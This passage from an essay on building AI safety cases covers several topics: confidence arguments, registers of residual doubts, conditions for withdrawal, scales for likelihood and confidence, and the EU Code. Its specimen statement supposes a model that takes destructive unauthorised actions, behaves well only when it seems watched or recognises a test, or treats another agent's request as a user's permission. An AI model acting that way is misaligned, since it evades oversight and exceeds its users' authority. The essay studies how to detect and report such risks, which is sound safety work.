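A list of assumptions does not show how much each one matters. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes dividing a safety case in two, an approach Graydon preferred to counting doubts. In the safety argument, the developer explains how it has dealt with each hazard. In the confidence argument, it explains why readers should trust each piece of evidence, inference and statement of context in the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues found that mixing the two produces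 long, rambling documents in which weak points are easy to miss.

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge. The developer can respond to one by changing the system, restricting its use, adding an independent line of argument or gathering more evidence. If a gap remains, the developer can accept it when evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist or when the rest of the argument hardly depends on the point.

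Their example is an insulin pump. One doubt is that a word processor might have corrupted the pump's design document. They accept this doubt because nobody has reported such faults in the software, and because tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the document. They also accept the doubt that patients might alter their pumps, partly because nobody has reported tampering. That reason is weaker, since patients who tamper with their pumps may well not report it. A better reason is that the pump's own checks would probably detect tampering.

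The same test separates trivial doubts about the example model from serious ones. If the count were wrong and the evaluators had done only 2,900 runs, the probability of the narrow claim would fall from 95.0% to 94.5%, so the argument hardly depends on the exact count. The doubt about unwatched tasks is serious because nobody has looked for failures there and a high enough failure rate on those tasks would make the full claim false.

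Hawkins and colleagues accept that writing a confidence argument for every link in a large safety case may be too much work, and would start with the links that matter most for reducing risk. They also recommend checking whether several lines of argument share a gap. For instance, a doubt about the example model's grader should appear in the argument once, with a note that it affects every run.

### Recording the doubts that remain

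Engineers keep a hazard log, a record of each known hazard and what they have done about it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends the same for frontier models. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulators expect risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the owner can stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

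A safety case can include a register of residual doubts. Each entry needs to state the doubt, the evidence so far, who accepted the doubt and why, and what would reopen the question. If no one is named, a doubt can stay on the register for years without anyone having decided that it is acceptable.

Registers of doubts tend to grow, and a reader may not find the one serious doubt among two hundred small ones. According to the Hazards Forum, safety cases for offshore installations are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one. The developer can reduce this problem by ranking the doubts and listing on the first page the few that could change the decision.

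### Withdrawing the claim

Test results describe a model at the time of testing, but people rely on them for as long as the model is in use. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson observe in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (2024) that much of the guidance on safety cases concerns the design stage. A safety case can take account of what happens after that stage by stating the conditions under which its claim would be withdrawn.

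Suppose the developer of the example model promises to withdraw the narrow claim if its probability, on the uniform prior, falls below 90%. If the model stays the same and someone notices every failure, tasks in use count in the same way as test runs:

| Failures so far | Total runs and tasks needed to keep the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2,300 |
| 1 | about 3,890 |
| 2 | about 5,320 |
| 3 | about 6,680 |

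After the 3,000 clean runs, a first failure would therefore trigger withdrawal only if it came within the next 890 or so tasks of the tested kinds. A model that fails in only 1 of 10,000 tasks, well within the limit, would still have about a 9% chance of failing at least once in those 890 tasks. The narrow claim could still be true after withdrawal, with a probability of about 80% even if the very next task failed.

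A condition like this is useful only if outsiders can tell when it has been met. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and many important commitments included phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A numerical condition is easier to check, but it gives the developer a reason not to look hard for failures, so someone else should have access to the logs.

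### Likelihood and quality of evidence in other fields

Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and doctors have tried to report how likely something is separately from how good the evidence is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines the likelihood terms by ranges of probability. Confidence is not meant to be read as a probability. It has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and depends on the evidence and on how much the evidence and the experts agree.

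The guidance addresses the tenant's problem from the first section, where a probability of 0.5 could mean either randomness or ignorance. Authors may not use "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. They should describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They normally give a probability only when confidence is at least high. When one finding depends on another, they should judge the certainty of each separately. An IPCC author might therefore call the narrow claim "very likely" and describe the evidence for the full claim as "limited", without giving the full claim a probability.

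*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets a similar rule for US intelligence agencies. Analysts must choose likelihood terms from a fixed list and may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. They should also state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap in the information, explain what follows if the assumption is wrong, and identify signs that would change their judgment. These correspond to a safety case's declared assumptions and conditions for withdrawal.

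The two lists give the same words different meanings:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

A 10% probability that a model is dangerous would be "very unlikely" on either scale, but a 40% probability would be "unlikely" only on the scale intelligence analysts use. A developer who uses such words should give the numbers next to them.

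The American experience also shows that adding a second scale can confuse people. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University describes years of confusion about levels of confidence. The 2007 version of the directive required them but didn't define them. Agencies then adopted different criteria, and senior readers complained when likelihood and confidence appeared together. The confusion continued after the 2015 rule, and many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

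The likelihood and confidence scales are not independent. In NIU's example, analysts can sensibly say that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and that they have moderate confidence in this judgment. But they can't sensibly say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade while reporting low confidence, because poor evidence cannot justify near-certainty. I think this is a reason to give the grounds for low confidence instead of only a grade. For example, "Nobody tested the model with unfamiliar tools" is harder to misread than "moderate confidence".

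Medicine has gone furthest in connecting the quality of evidence to decisions. Many writers of clinical guidelines use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low, and assessors lower the rating for faults they find. Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues explain in *GRADE Certainty Ratings* that, under a 2017 definition, the rating expresses how sure we can be that a treatment's real effect is above or below a chosen threshold, or within a given range. The narrow claim, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, has the same form.

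On this definition, certainty sounds much like a probability, but assessors also lower it for faults that a study's statistics do not reflect. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) covers one such fault, indirectness, which arises when the patients or treatments in a study differ from those a guideline is meant for. The full claim has the same problem because it covers the untested kinds of task.

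Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, say that guideline writers should generally make a strong recommendation only when certainty is high or moderate, and a conditional one when it is low, except in special circumstances. A regulator could adopt a similar rule and allow unrestricted release only if the evidence covers the whole deployment. The comparison is limited because a doctor can often adjust a conditional recommendation to one patient, while a model's release may affect millions of people at once.

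### How readers interpret words and ranges

People can agree on a verbal term for probability while having different odds in mind. *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent, describes a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

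David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms on members of the public in a 2014 study, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and said what probability each one conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the sentences included the numerical range beside the verbal term, the answers matched the official meanings better, and people distinguished more clearly between the terms. If readers interpret risk reports the same way, they will take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the developer intended, and "very likely safe" to mean a lower one.

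Not all experts know the official meanings either. For *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors and found that physical scientists were more familiar with the guidance than other experts.

A developer may worry that people will trust it less if it publishes a range. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments, published in 2020, on how stating uncertainty affects trust. The experiments had 5,780 participants in total, and one took place on the BBC News website. Participants read factual claims on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty in words or numbers. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

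This favours writing "95%, with a range of 80% to 100%" over "95%, though there is some uncertainty". It is weaker evidence of how readers would respond to a range of 0 to 1, which they might take for evasion, or to a company with a financial interest in the answer. People react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to the equivalent 90% chance of surviving, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest reporting both. A developer that publishes the 95% for the narrow claim should add that, on the same assumptions, there is a 5% chance that the model exceeds the limit on tested tasks.

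### Does a safety case encourage advocacy?

All these methods depend on developers being willing to write down what they do not know, and a document whose purpose is to argue for safety may discourage that. The judge who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan described its safety case as a large amount of paper that called the aircraft safe when it manifestly was not (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and they missed obvious risks. The inquiry recommended calling such documents "Risk Cases" instead.

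Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a similar worry about frontier models in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. Researchers who have to argue that a model is safe may start to interpret the evidence as showing that it is. This bias would be worse if the company would proceed even if they failed to make the case, because everyone would then want the document to look as good as possible. Greenblatt prefers a risk report that sets out the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, interviews with employees, and cases where the evidence cannot rule out a risk. He thinks the report need not reach a conclusion about the level of risk, but that outside experts without a conflict of interest should review it.

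The main counterargument, which Greenblatt also presents, is that developers should bear the burden of proof because they can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. If they have to prove safety, a lack of evidence is a reason to stop, whereas readers may take a report of no compelling evidence of danger as permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but doubts that a bad safety case would make anyone stop them. The proposed compromise is that developers should say when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and could include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

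Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already consists of evidence about risk, collected from the start of development until the system is retired. They think most work on safety cases for frontier models uses the term without following this method, because it concentrates on testing a finished model before release. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, and a bird-strike test is only one part of the argument for its safety. They want developers to record, for example, how they chose training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, what safeguards they added when that was not enough, and which remaining risks they accepted.

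For the example model, evidence of this kind might be a record that its training included many tasks with unfamiliar tools, which would be some reason to expect it to behave well on them. But the comparison with engines is weaker than it looks, because engineers can usually predict what a design change will do, while developers, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, learn what a model can do by testing it. A training decision is therefore often good evidence of safety only if a later test shows that it worked.

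Collecting evidence earlier also doesn't remove the pressure that worries Greenblatt, since a company can be just as selective over a longer period. Hawkins (2025) takes that pressure more seriously in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposing a method that aims to counter confirmation bias and paperwork written after the fact by making developers look for ways the system may be unsafe. This comes close to what Greenblatt wants, and an outside reviewer could check whether the developers searched seriously.

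Nobody has settled with data whether safety cases work. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defends the method but acknowledges criticism that there is little robust evidence for its effectiveness, and says that industries adopt it because it seems sensible. Changing the title to "risk report" would probably change little if the same people wrote it under the same pressure. What the document has to contain and who can check it seem more important to me than its name.

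### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for the limits of their assessment, such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities.

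The most useful requirement is that, before putting a model on the market, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These are close to conditions for withdrawal. Signatories must also reassess their safety policy at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate, for example after a serious incident or near miss.

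The Code does not require companies to distinguish ignorance from disbelief. A signatory could cover both with one safety margin, and the AI Office would then not know whether the margin allowed for bad results or for missing ones. But a company can give more detail in its report, with a statement like the following.

### A specimen statement

This is what the developer of the example model could publish:

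> The example model takes a destructive unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks of the six kinds we tested. We ran 500 tasks of each kind and saw no such action. The probability of this claim is 95% if every failure rate was equally likely before testing, and 80% to 100% over a wider set of starting assumptions. These figures assume that the runs were independent, that their mix matches real use, that our grader caught every failure, and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The tests don't give a probability for the whole deployment, because four kinds of task, which make up 10% of expected use, remain untested. If the model fails no more often on these than on the tested kinds, the claim holds for the whole deployment whenever it holds for the tested kinds, but we have no direct evidence for that assumption. The untested kinds, from most to least worrying, are tasks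 that appear unmonitored to the model, because its good behaviour in tests may depend on being monitored; work with unfamiliar tools, because a command may do more damage than the model predicts; very long tasks, because the model may lose track of what the user has allowed; and work alongside other agents, because the model may treat another agent's request as a user's permission. We will withdraw the claim about the tested kinds if its probability falls below 90%, which would happen if the model failed once in the next 890 tasks of those kinds or if we found one failure that our grader missed in the original runs. We will also withdraw it if we retrain the model or find that it behaves differently when it recognises a test. We will withdraw the assumption about the untested kinds if the model fails in any of the first 150 such tasks.

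All the numbers except the 150 tasks come from the earlier sections on additive probability and ranges. If the model failed equally often on tested and untested kinds of task, the chance of a failure in the first 150 tasks of the untested kinds would be just under 5%, given the clean runs and a uniform prior. A failure there would be a good reason to doubt that the rates are equal. If the failure rate on those tasks were 1 in 50, the model would have about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150.

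The ranking is a judgement, and a reader who knows more about agents might put the fourth condition first. The statement includes a reason for each rank so that readers can challenge the ranking. A real developer would also have to admit that its list of conditions might be incomplete and that the 10% figure was only a forecast of how people would use the model.

### What a decision-maker can do with it

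Someone who reads only that the model is "95% safe" will probably apply the figure to every task. The example statement lets a regulator approve the six kinds of task that were tested and postpone a decision on the others.

It also shows whether the choice of prior affects the decision. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing the model for the tested kinds would do three times as much harm if the narrow claim is false as good if it is true. Release is then worthwhile if the claim's probability is above 75%, which holds across the whole range of 80% to 100%. If the harm would be five times the benefit, the threshold rises to 83%. The 95% figure is still above the threshold, but the lower end of the range is not, so a cautious regulator could ask for about 240 more clean runs, which would raise the lower end to the threshold. A regulator who saw only the 95% would approve the release without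 knowing that the decision depended on the prior.

Readers who have to decide about the whole deployment can supply their own credence in the linking assumption. If they are 70% confident that the untested kinds are no riskier than the tested ones, and this confidence does not depend on the failure rate for the tested kinds, the full claim has a probability of at least 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67%. At 30% confidence, the lower bound is about 29%. The linking assumption is still difficult to judge, but readers can see that they need to judge it and can ask an expert on agents about it.

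A regulator with money for one more test can start at the top of the list. If the evaluators cannot make the model believe that nobody is watching, the regulator can require permanent monitoring for those tasks, or start instead with a test the evaluators can run, such as giving the model unfamiliar tools. After release, anyone with access to the logs can check whether the developer should have withdrawn its claim.
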